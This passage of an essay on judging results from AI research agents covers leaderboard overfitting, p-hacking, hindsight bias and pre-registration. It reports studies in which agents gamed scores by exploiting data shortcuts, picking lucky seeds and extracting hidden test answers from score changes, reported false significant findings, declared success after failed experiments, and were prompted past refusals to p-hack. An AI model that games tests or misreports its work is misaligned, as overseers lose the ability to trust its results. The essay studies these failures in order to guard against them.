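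The Ladder guarantees only that the best score is roughly right. Its worst-case error grows as (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3), for *k* submissions and *n* questions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the contestant with the random answer sheets can cause an error that grows as √(*k* ÷ *n*), which is much larger when there are many submissions. By the proven bound, the Ladder would still need several hundred thousand questions to guarantee 5-point accuracy after 150 submissions. In practice, it withstood a version of the random-answer attack on a test of 4,000 questions. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, it gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

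An agent working with the Ladder can't tell a near miss from a very bad result, and it never learns of real improvements smaller than the margin. That is a serious loss for a system that works by adjusting to results. The two Claude models that lost half their efficiency in TasteVal had no scores at all, so the Ladder should reduce efficiency by less than that, but nobody in these studies measured how much less.

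*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine agents working together, each with its own record, would need about nine times as much data as one. The company can avoid this by treating the whole team as a single contestant with one shared record.

### Why reuse has often done little harm

The standard tests of machine learning have held up better than these results would suggest. Researchers have reused ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, in thousands of papers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on newly built test sets. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but each point of improvement on the old sets went with more than a point on the new ones, so the earlier progress had been real. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites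 a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little overfitting from reuse. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as deeply surprised by such findings.

One possible reason is that people often use a test only to see whether their latest method clearly beats their previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that these people are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) looks for an explanation in compression, the same idea as counting bits. A method that can be described in a few words can't capture many quirks of particular test questions.

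This history is good evidence that reusing a large test set is less dangerous than the worst-case theory suggests. It is weaker evidence about agents that can submit hundreds of times a day, use every digit of the score and look for patterns in how the score changes. We can also learn little from it about small test sets, and alignment tests are often small because good examples of deception or manipulation take a lot of work to write.

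### Nine agents and one number

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account of the Anthropic experiment with nine copies of Claude. The experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The metric was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

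PGR = (trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% when trained on correct answers, a new method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model scores no better than its teacher.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, each started with a different vague suggestion. They reached 0.97 in five days, with a combined 800 hours of work. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

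The 0.97 came from a test set whose answers the agents couldn't see, but they could submit predictions to it as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it essentially a validation set. PGR also magnifies noise because it divides by the gap. With the 20-point gap in the example, a 2-point error in the strong model's score moves the PGR by 0.1, and the best of 150 equally good methods would look 0.27 too high. Noise of that size could produce a PGR like the researchers' 0.23, but it could hardly produce 0.97.

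Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two leading methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. In Anthropic's figures, the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. The agents had chosen both methods for their results on chat, so the 0.94 on mathematics is strong evidence that they had found a real improvement. It is less clear how widely the improvement applies, and the best method's 0.97 on chat would have been a bad forecast of its score on code.

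A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it used one that had scored 0.78 in the original search. That method corrects the weak teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too faint to help on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The trial shows that a high score on small models can fail to carry over to production, but it is only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

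### Hacks that a submission limit didn't stop

The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited accidents in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the task was to judge them with the weak teacher's help. One agent repeatedly trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest copy and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out a few of the hidden answers by making small changes to their submissions and seeing how the score changed. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

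Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Agents need no submissions to work out two of the hacks, ignoring the teacher and running the code. Extracting hidden answers does require submissions, but the agents first picked out the five examples they were least sure of, so they needed very few.

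Limiting what each reply reveals would work better against some of these tricks. One answer out of a thousand changes a score by a tenth of a point, so under the Ladder an agent testing single answers would usually see the previous best score again. Much of the gain from choosing lucky seeds would also fall below the Ladder's margin. The Ladder would not stop the mathematics shortcut, which raises the score by a large amount and would do so on new questions too. Wen and colleagues had included harder problems from different sources in their tests to catch methods that didn't generalise, and these hacks passed them.

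### Choosing the analysis

Selection can also happen after a single experiment, when the agent decides how to analyse it. Suppose the chatbot's new score is disappointing. The agent could leave out questions with disputed answers, count a hedged reply as standing firm, or report only the questions about geography. Each choice may be defensible, but if the agent makes it after seeing how it changes the score, the reported score is again the best of many.

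Researchers often judge a result by its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong if there were no real effect, and call the result significant if that value is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, a single analysis fixed in advance will be significant 5% of the time, but the best of 20 independent analyses will be significant 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). Searching for an analysis that gives a significant result is called p-hacking, and it is common. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a survey of American psychologists in which 38% admitted to deciding whether to exclude data after looking at how that affected the results.

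Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would produce significant results on request. They ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published political science papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused when asked explicitly and described the request as misconduct. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises this and a similar study. Prompts designed to get round the refusal did inflate the estimates, while suggesting a direction shifted them only modestly.

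Agents can report false findings even when nobody asks them to cheat. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no effects in them and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of runs reported a significant result. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, about what one would expect from reporting the best of 15 independent analyses. GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%, which corresponds to the best of about 41. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

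Even a stated opinion may be enough to bias the result an agent reports. Miao and colleagues told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others that it strengthens it, then asked both groups for a rigorous analysis of the same survey. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Some gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that there was no effect to find. Agents have many analyses to choose from. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which used the same immigration question, repeated runs of Codex varied in method as much as human research teams did, and runs of Claude Code varied substantially more.

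Reading the final report is a poor defence. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the agents' analyses passed a methodological review by another AI model. At least two of three human experts approved 78% of the analyses in a smaller sample. An analysis can be respectable and still be the one in a hundred that gave the desired answer, so the reviewers weren't necessarily careless.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent. The supervisor resets it, runs it many times on random parts of the data, and counts how often it picks the same analysis. Let *λ* be how often the agent picks that analysis when its result looks at least as favourable as the original, divided by how often the agent picks it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected *p*-value is *λ* times the reported one. In one test, GPT-6-Luna was explicitly trying to restrain its own search, but *λ* was still 2.42, which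 would turn a *p*-value of 0.03 into 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. The method requires many repeat runs and an agent that behaves fairly consistently, and it can't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

### Which remedy removes which bias

A company with a promising result needs to know what could have inflated it before paying for a remedy. The cheap ones work, but only on particular problems:

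| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh seeds for the winner | Luck in training | Luck with the questions, shortcuts | A few more runs |
| New questions of the same kind | Luck with the old questions, and whatever the agent learned about them | Shortcuts that also work on the new questions | Writing the questions |
| New datasets and models | Gains peculiar to the original data or model | Faults common to all the tests | A failure may be hard to interpret |
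| Limited feedback | Much of the leakage during the search | Luck in a fixed list of methods, large shortcuts | Slower progress |
| Replaying the agent | Choosing an analysis for its result | A bad analysis that the agent always chooses | Many repeat runs |

None of these would correct the error in the scoring script that counted "Sydney and not Canberra" as a right answer, if every test used the same script. For other errors, it makes sense to start with new seeds, which are easy enough to run on every serious candidate and will eliminate many of them. New questions and datasets are scarcer, so it makes sense to keep them for the methods that survive.

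Whoever does the final scoring should also take no part in the search. In one experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agents knew that a held-out set existed, but only the experimenters could score anything on it, and only after each run had ended. The experimenters had also found that the error reports the agents received could leak the expected answers, so they had removed the answers from those reports.

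A new dataset stops being an independent test once somebody acts on its result. If the winner fails on fresh questions and the supervisor sends the agent back to try again, testing the next attempt on the same questions begins to select for methods that happen to do well on them. Even using fresh questions each time can still mislead her if she stops at the first success. A useless method with a 5% chance of passing each test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

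## What it takes to understand a result after it has arrived

A gain can hold up on fresh seeds and new questions even when nobody knows what caused it. Suppose the company has fixed its scoring script, trained the chatbot five more times and confirmed that the arithmetic problems raise its score from 62% to 70%. The agent had proposed the problems on the theory that practice with definite answers would teach the chatbot to stick to an answer, but the score might have risen for some other reason.

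Understanding a result here means being able to say correctly which part of the method produces the effect, when the effect will vanish and what a new experiment will show. Further experiments can check all of these answers, so the supervisor doesn't have to rely on a feeling of having understood. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and it doesn't require anyone to know what happens inside the network, though that may help.

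A high score can come without any understanding of the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a team of agents that worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. They scored the team on a single benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

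A readable write-up isn't enough to understand a result either. In most of their runs, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and a monitoring model rejected papers that misdescribed the code. A reader could therefore learn what the agent had done and what effect it intended. But the paper on the best method against deception lists six kinds of training example, and a reader can't tell from it which of them mattered.

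A plausible story is easy to mistake for understanding because it gives a reason for the result. One quick check is to ask whether an equally plausible story could have explained the opposite result. For example, if the arithmetic problems had made the chatbot give in more often, someone could have said that working through problems teaches a chatbot to reconsider its answers.

### Explanations that come after the result

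People tend to overrate explanations of things they already know happened. PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005) summarises three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published under that title in 1975. People who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. They were mostly unaware of this, and they overestimated what they would have known beforehand. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", now better known as hindsight bias.

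Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a success from 2021, with 890 people and an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and failures from 2024 and 2025. Whatever the replications show, supervisors have reason to be careful, because the NLP researchers who couldn't reliably pick the better of two ideas would probably have had little trouble explaining the winners afterwards.

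Researchers sometimes present an explanation they thought of after seeing the results as if they had held it all along. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) named this practice "hypothesizing after the results are known" and reported survey evidence that some forms of it are common and widely disapproved of. *The Costs of HARKing* compares it to firing at a barn wall, painting targets around the bullet holes and claiming to be a good shot.

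The same article defends the practice against Kerr's charges, arguing that the supposed costs are misconceived, lack evidence or come from other practices, or that Kerr ignores the protection that reviewers and public data provide. The last point has some force, because people who can see the data and materials can judge the hypothesis for themselves, no matter when someone thought of it. It is less reassuring for AI research agents, whose developers often release no seeds or execution records, as Ding and colleagues found.

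Agents can also misreport whether there is a result to explain. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a group of AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers, from idea to finished text, and three of the attempts failed. The agents repeatedly declared success after experiments that had plainly gone wrong, and in their write-ups they described modest work as "the first ever paper" in its area. In one case the agents went on to test a hypothesis against a method that was performing 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

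Trehan and Chopra traced much of this optimism to the agents that evaluated the experiments, which read reports from the agents that ran them but did not look at the raw output. Sometimes the reports were also about the wrong method. On one project, training ran too slowly, so the coding agent replaced the planned system with a simpler standard one. Any explanation of the planned system's performance would have been about a system that nobody ran.

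Four attempts are too few to tell how common these failures are, and the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. The advice to judge results from raw output still seems sound for newer agents, because they can write a confident summary as easily as an accurate one.

### Whether prediction counts for more than accommodation

It seems dishonest to pretend that an explanation came before a result when it came after. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, points out that this reaction makes most sense if fitting a theory to known results gives it less support than predicting them. Philosophers have argued about whether it does since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to.

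The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that favours prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred tosses in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same data, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so she almost certainly has a method that works.

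Roger White generalises this by comparing a theorist's reliability to an archer's aim. A theory's fit with the data is evidence that whatever led the theorist to it tends to lead to the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit that data.

Peter Lipton argues that people who have to fit a theory to an awkward fact often fudge the theory, adding something that makes it worse. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Someone who predicts a fact correctly has not had to fudge the theory to fit it.

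Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, put the blame on overfitting, which means fitting the accidents in the data as well as the pattern. They draw on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of theory will predict new data:

estimated accuracy = log P(data | best-fitting version) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a theory with two parameters has a log probability of −100, and a more elaborate one with ten fits better, at −95. Subtracting *k* gives estimates of −102 and −105, so the simpler theory should predict better.

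The best reply is that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data doesn't in itself make it more credible, even if a lucky guess turns out to be right. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and in Keynes's view that reason makes the hypothesis more credible.

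Colin Howson adds a case where accommodation works well. Someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the urn's tickets are black comes entirely from those draws, and they strongly support it. The company's claim that its arithmetic method scores about 70% is similar, because it comes entirely from the five new runs.

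Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has its own advantage. A scientist who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to fake data that fit it, but data collected before the hypothesis existed can't have been faked to fit it. Supervisors therefore have good reason not to let an agent that has made a prediction control how that prediction is scored.

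The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Many philosophers accept that prediction is useful as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody has fudged. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a problem only if nothing guards against overfitting, and they don't think a theory's history matters to someone who can compute and compare Akaike scores directly.

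A supervisor usually can't do that. She sees the explanation an agent offers, but may not know how many others it considered or how freely it adjusted this one. A successful prediction therefore gives her evidence that the explanation is right, provided the result would have been unlikely otherwise. The agent's prediction that arithmetic would raise the score doesn't meet that condition, because agents expect all their proposals to raise the score and a rise would also fit many other explanations.

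### From a surprising score to a tested explanation

The company could start by changing one thing at a time. It has already considered replacing the arithmetic with recipes, to see whether any extra training data would do. It could also keep the arithmetic and remove parts of it. Each worked problem contains the question, several lines of working, a final answer and a line that checks the answer. Suppose the company trains each version with five seeds and gets these averages:

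| Examples added to the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Full arithmetic problems | 70% |
| Recipes | 63% |
| Arithmetic with the final answer only | 63% |
| Arithmetic with working and answer, but no check | 64% |

Differences of a point or two could be noise. The recipes show that extra data alone explains little of the gain. The version with only final answers offers plenty of practice with definite answers but hardly helps, which counts against the agent's theory. Most of the gain disappears when the checking line is removed.

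This suggests a new explanation, that the chatbot has learned to check its answer again when a user objects. Nobody thought of it until the table was complete, so the table can't also serve as a test of it. It does make some risky predictions, though, which is what the philosopher Karl Popper demanded of a scientific theory:

- If the chatbot may reply with only one word, it has no room to check anything, and the gain should vanish.
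- If the chatbot's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it, it should accept the correction more often than before. The agent's theory implies that it should become more stubborn.
- Recipes should work about as well as arithmetic if each one ends by checking the quantities.

Suppose that the trained chatbot does no better than the original with one-word replies, that it accepts 74% of valid corrections, up from 65%, and that the recipes with checks bring the original test score to 69%.

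A rough calculation shows how much three successful predictions should raise the supervisor's confidence. Before the tests, she might have given the checking explanation a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose each prediction was certain to succeed if the explanation was right and had a one-in-four chance if it was wrong. Each success then multiplies the odds by 4, so three successes raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. That is somewhat too high, because the tests aren't fully independent and no explanation guarantees a result. If she had instead predicted that a sixth training run would also score about 70%, success would hardly have changed the odds, since the rival explanations also implied that score.

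The explanation that survived came after the results, unlike the one that failed. Timing mattered less than whether the explanation passed tests that its rivals would probably have failed. The company also learned that it doesn't need arithmetic and shouldn't expect the gain in a product that gives very short replies.

Removing parts one at a time can mislead if the parts interact. Suppose a method has two components and either is enough for the full gain. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so someone who stopped there would conclude that both were useless. Testing every combination would reveal the mistake, but *k* components have 2ᵏ combinations. For six components, with five seeds per combination and forty minutes per run, that comes to 320 runs and about 213 hours of training.

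Chen and colleagues took a cheaper approach to a real case. They wanted to know whether their agents had reduced sycophancy, the habit of giving in to users, through better training data or a better training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve. They reran the whole search with some options forbidden:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
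|---|---|
| Training on example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Training on example answers, with freedom to build their own data | 4.5% |
| The same freedom, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate another copy of itself, such as one that no user is pressuring. Allowing self-distillation accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between 4.5% and 26.4%, while allowing new data to be built made no visible difference. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to activation steering, which makes the copy a better teacher by shifting its internal signals away from sycophancy.

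Each row comes from a single run of the search. In other experiments on the same task, Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs varied by more than the six-to-nine-point gaps they were trying to measure. The final step from 18.7% to 26.4% is within that range, so it may be luck, while the 14-point jump from self-distillation is more convincing. The comparison also covers only the benchmarks the agents were optimising, so it doesn't show which ingredient makes the improvement carry over to new situations.

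Wen and colleagues' explanation still needs a test of this kind. They point out that the method, which worked on mathematics but failed on code, relies on the strong model's untrained judgements, which are much weaker on code. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them. If it is right, the method should work on code once somebody improves the model's judgements of code, and an experiment that tried this could prove the explanation wrong.

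### Complicated methods and alien ones

The more parts a method has, the harder it is to find out which ones matter. Both Anthropic studies therefore tracked how complicated the agents' methods became.

Wen and colleagues counted lines of code and pseudocode, and had Claude rate the code's complexity. Complexity rose along with the score early in the search, then stayed almost flat while the score kept improving. They add that their agents usually ran their own tests of the components and dropped the ones that had no effect.

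Chen and colleagues had a model rate the complexity of each method from 1 to 100, based on its written description. A rating up to 15 means a single standard training step, and one above 80 means six or more interacting pieces. For all ten alignment failures they studied, complexity rose during the search. More complex methods also scored higher, but mainly because both complexity and scores rose over time. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the correlation weakened or reversed.

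The studies used different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear why complexity levelled off in only one of them. Neither found good evidence that agents need ever more complicated methods to keep improving. A supervisor can therefore reasonably ask an agent to simplify its best method and see how much of the gain remains.

A simple method can still be baffling. The arithmetic problems, for example, would get a very low complexity rating. Wen and colleagues use "alien science" to mean ideas that people would not have considered. Their example is Overlap Density, a method for choosing which of the weak teacher's labels to train on. It scores the labels on a combination of four measures, including whether examples that the strong model represents similarly have the same label, and keeps the top-scoring half. It recovered 0.75 of the performance gap.

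People can study Overlap Density even if it doesn't seem natural to them. Four measures give 16 combinations to test, which is manageable. Wen and colleagues say they can still understand all their agents' ideas, and that checking the ideas takes far less time than inventing them would. They expect this to change, and science to become "merely hill-climbing", if developers reward agents only for results.

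One proposal is legibility training, which would teach agents to produce work that people can follow. If developers rewarded explanations that readers found convincing, agents would learn to persuade readers even when the explanations were wrong. Developers would do better to give readers the explanation, ask them to forecast the results of several new experiments, and reward the agent when the forecasts were right.

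Wen and colleagues are less worried that agents lack research taste. They argue that if taste just means choosing directions that end up scoring well, trying many different directions may substitute for it, and that an elegant idea can lose to a crude one. Trehan and Chopra use the word to mean the ability to notice that an experiment is badly designed. Their agents lacked this ability when they ran one project with a single seed and planned another around pre-recorded data, although its method had to learn from live interaction. Trying more directions doesn't fix this problem, because a badly designed experiment can still produce a high score.

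### Whether a safety decision needs an explanation

All this testing takes time, and a company with a good score may wonder whether it is worth the trouble. There is a short argument that it is:

1. A score alone supports claims only about the conditions tested.
2. Safety decisions concern conditions that nobody has tested.
3. So scores alone can't justify a safety decision.

People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they were mostly right to. This is a good objection to refusing to use a training method until somebody can explain what it does inside the network.

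But doctors did understand a fair amount about aspirin in the sense used here. Comparing a drug with a dummy pill removes one component, and comparing doses changes one factor at a time. Doctors could say which ingredient worked, how much people needed and which patients should avoid it without knowing the mechanism.

Medicine also has the advantage that next year's patients will be much like this year's, whereas an AI company may apply a training method to a new model that differs from the old one in ways nobody has measured. Unlike an infection, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

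The other objection, that varied tests can stand in for an explanation, shows that the first premise is too strong as written. Polling 1,000 randomly chosen voters provides evidence about millions of others, and a chatbot's score on 1,000 random questions likewise supports a claim about all questions of that kind. If the tests cover enough kinds of situation, the company may not need to know why the method works.

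Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Their agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, except in a few single-benchmark trials like the one on prompt injection. For each of the ten alignment failures, the top method then beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another. The researchers got these results without a tested explanation of why most of the methods worked.

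However, when Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different points in the rankings for two of the failures, deception and prompt injection, most of the safety gain had come by the middle of the ranking. Above that, higher benchmark scores brought little or no improvement that Petri could detect. On its scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, a method near the bottom of the deception ranking got 8.1, one near the middle got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

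Unlike a pollster, who can sample from a list of voters, the people who write the tests also have no list of the situations a model will meet. They choose which differences to include and can miss one that matters, as happened with the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues' harder problems failed to expose.

So the first premise should be that a score supports claims about the kinds of conditions the tests represent. The second premise then holds for only some safety decisions. A company can rely mostly on scores if it releases a chatbot for one narrow purpose, tests it on a random sample of real requests and keeps monitoring it. It can't do that if it wants to use the same training on a much more capable model, because it has no sample from the conditions it cares about.

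An explanation may be wrong, so the company still needs tests, but it can use the explanation to decide which tests to add. The arithmetic method could have passed tests on law, medicine and geography in ten languages and still have been useless in a voice assistant that answers in a word or two. Nobody had a reason to vary the length of the reply until the checking explanation implied that it would matter.

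## Fixing the claim before the result: pre-registration

The checking explanation gained support because it correctly predicted three results that the other explanations would probably have got wrong. Those predictions would be much weaker evidence if the agent had written them after seeing the results, and a supervisor couldn't tell from the final report whether it had.

Pre-registration means recording, before anyone sees the results, what a study will test and how people will judge the outcome. The record is time-stamped and can't be altered, so a supervisor can use it to check that a prediction came before the results and that the agent didn't choose its analysis or its standard of success to suit the scores.

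### What the plan fixes

Suppose the company wants to train its next chatbot on recipes that end with a check, instead of on arithmetic. These recipes did well on the old questions, so the company registers a test on new ones:

| Part of the plan | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Do recipes with a final check make the chatbot keep right answers more often than the same recipes without one? |
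| Measure | The share of 1,000 new questions on which the chatbot keeps a right answer, according to the corrected script |
| Number of runs | Ten seeds for each kind of recipe |
| Stopping rule | Nobody looks at the scores until all 20 runs are complete, and only a hardware failure justifies repeating a run |
| Analysis | The difference between the two averages, with a 95% interval, counting every completed run |
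| Standard of success | A difference of at least three points, with an interval that excludes zero |
| Claim | On success, "a final check helps this chatbot keep right answers to factual questions"; otherwise, no claim |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. If the check has no effect, an agent that tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

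Writing the claim down before the experiment prevents it from being broadened after the results are in. Without a written claim, a three-point gain on factual questions could easily be reported as evidence that the chatbot now resists manipulation.

Anyone with access to a text file can edit it, so the company also needs a way to prove that the plan hasn't changed. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing "three points" to "two points" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash. The company can publish the hash, keep the plan private, and release the plan along with the results. Anyone can then hash the plan and compare the two strings.

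The hash doesn't prove when the company wrote the plan, so the company has to post the hash somewhere it can't backdate the entry, such as a public registry. The hash also doesn't prove there was only one plan. An agent could register twenty plans and reveal the one that succeeded, unless the registry shows how many the agent submitted.

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) used hashes to prevent their software from running a changed plan. SlowLab tests how well AI agents manage a year of slow experiments in a simulated greenhouse. The main run could not start unless 167 files matched their registered hashes. The lock also covered the prompts, model identities and computing environment. Ding and Feng locked the main analysis code later, while the experiments were running but before any scores existed.

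Ding and Feng also had to commit to the random seed that generated the test greenhouses without revealing it. A plain hash might not have kept the seed secret, because someone could hash one likely number after another until a hash matched. They therefore used a salted hash, which adds a random string to the secret before hashing and makes such guessing impractical. However, they left the pre-registration documents themselves out of the lock. The documents were in a repository before the run, but Ding and Feng recorded their hashes only afterwards.

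### The record in human research, and changes of plan

Psychologists took up pre-registration after many published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published studies. Only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

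Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they review a plan and decide whether to publish the study before the results exist. Vaccaro, citing Scheel and colleagues (2021) among others, reports that preregistered studies show smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers usually choose whether to register and may do so more often when they are unsure of the answer.

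Registration also doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow the plan, and sometimes they shouldn't. After the first part of the SlowLab run, Ding and Feng found that their software had been passing settings in the wrong order to the numerical optimiser, the main comparison for the AI agents. They fixed the error under a new lock and reran all 192 of the optimiser's campaigns, along with the parts of 26 agent campaigns that a related fault had affected.

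The correction raised the optimiser's average score from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. Its lead over one of the three AI models, which could have been chance at 1.43, grew to 3.99, too large a gap to be plausibly explained by chance. Readers have reason to distrust a late correction that strengthens the main result. Here they can see that the prompts and the rule for tuning the optimiser stayed the same, and Ding and Feng published both the original and the corrected results, so readers can compare them.

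A change of plan is harder to defend if it doesn't correct an error. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) tested a system in which an AI agent chooses its own research question, carries out the study and writes the paper. The registered plan was to report five runs and leave out an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as one of the five and skip the final run. The pilot had used identical instructions and settings, and the paper reports the change as a deviation. But Fujimura already knew the pilot had succeeded, and might not have counted it if it had failed.

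Registration didn't prevent either change, but it made both visible. Vaccaro accepts departures from a plan on that basis, if researchers disclose and justify them.

### Registering a study without a hypothesis

A company can register a study without predicting the result, as long as its plan states what the company will conclude from each possible result. A hill-climbing agent often has no hypothesis worth testing, since it expects all its proposals to help, and the supervisor can't say which ones will.

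The company can therefore register a decision rule. The rule might let the agent try up to 150 methods, then have a separate program retrain the top scorer with ten new seeds and test it on 1,000 new questions. If the method beats the untrained chatbot by at least five points, the company will claim that it makes the chatbot give in less on questions of this kind. Nobody has to guess which method will win, and the odd-looking arithmetic problems have the same chance as a conventional idea.

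The supervisor can also record a forecast and score it later. Suppose she gives the winning method a 30% chance of passing. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a supervisor writes down a 30% chance that a method will pass. Her score is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the method passes and 0 if it fails. She therefore scores 0.49 if it passes and 0.09 if it fails, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. She can learn little from one score, but she can use her average over fifty experiments to judge whether to take her own surprise seriously. Because she wrote the forecasts down, she doesn't have to rely on her memory of what she expected, which hindsight can distort.

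Or the agent can explore freely, label everything it finds as exploratory, and then register one confirming run on data it hasn't used. The company did this with the recipes.

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments in which AI models are the subjects, as the chatbot is here. It allows plans in stages if researchers register the rules for moving between stages in advance. For example, a researcher might register that the model will get 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

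In the template, researchers give the exact version of the model, its settings and the full text of every prompt. They also state how they will treat refusals and malformed answers and, if another model does the scoring, which model and which instructions they will use. They must say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Someone who tested fifteen prompts before choosing one may have chosen it because it gave the expected answer, though testing several isn't necessarily wrong.

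These details can decide the result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. Registering a single version would still be rather arbitrary, so Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions and a rule for combining them.

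### The August study: a paper before every score

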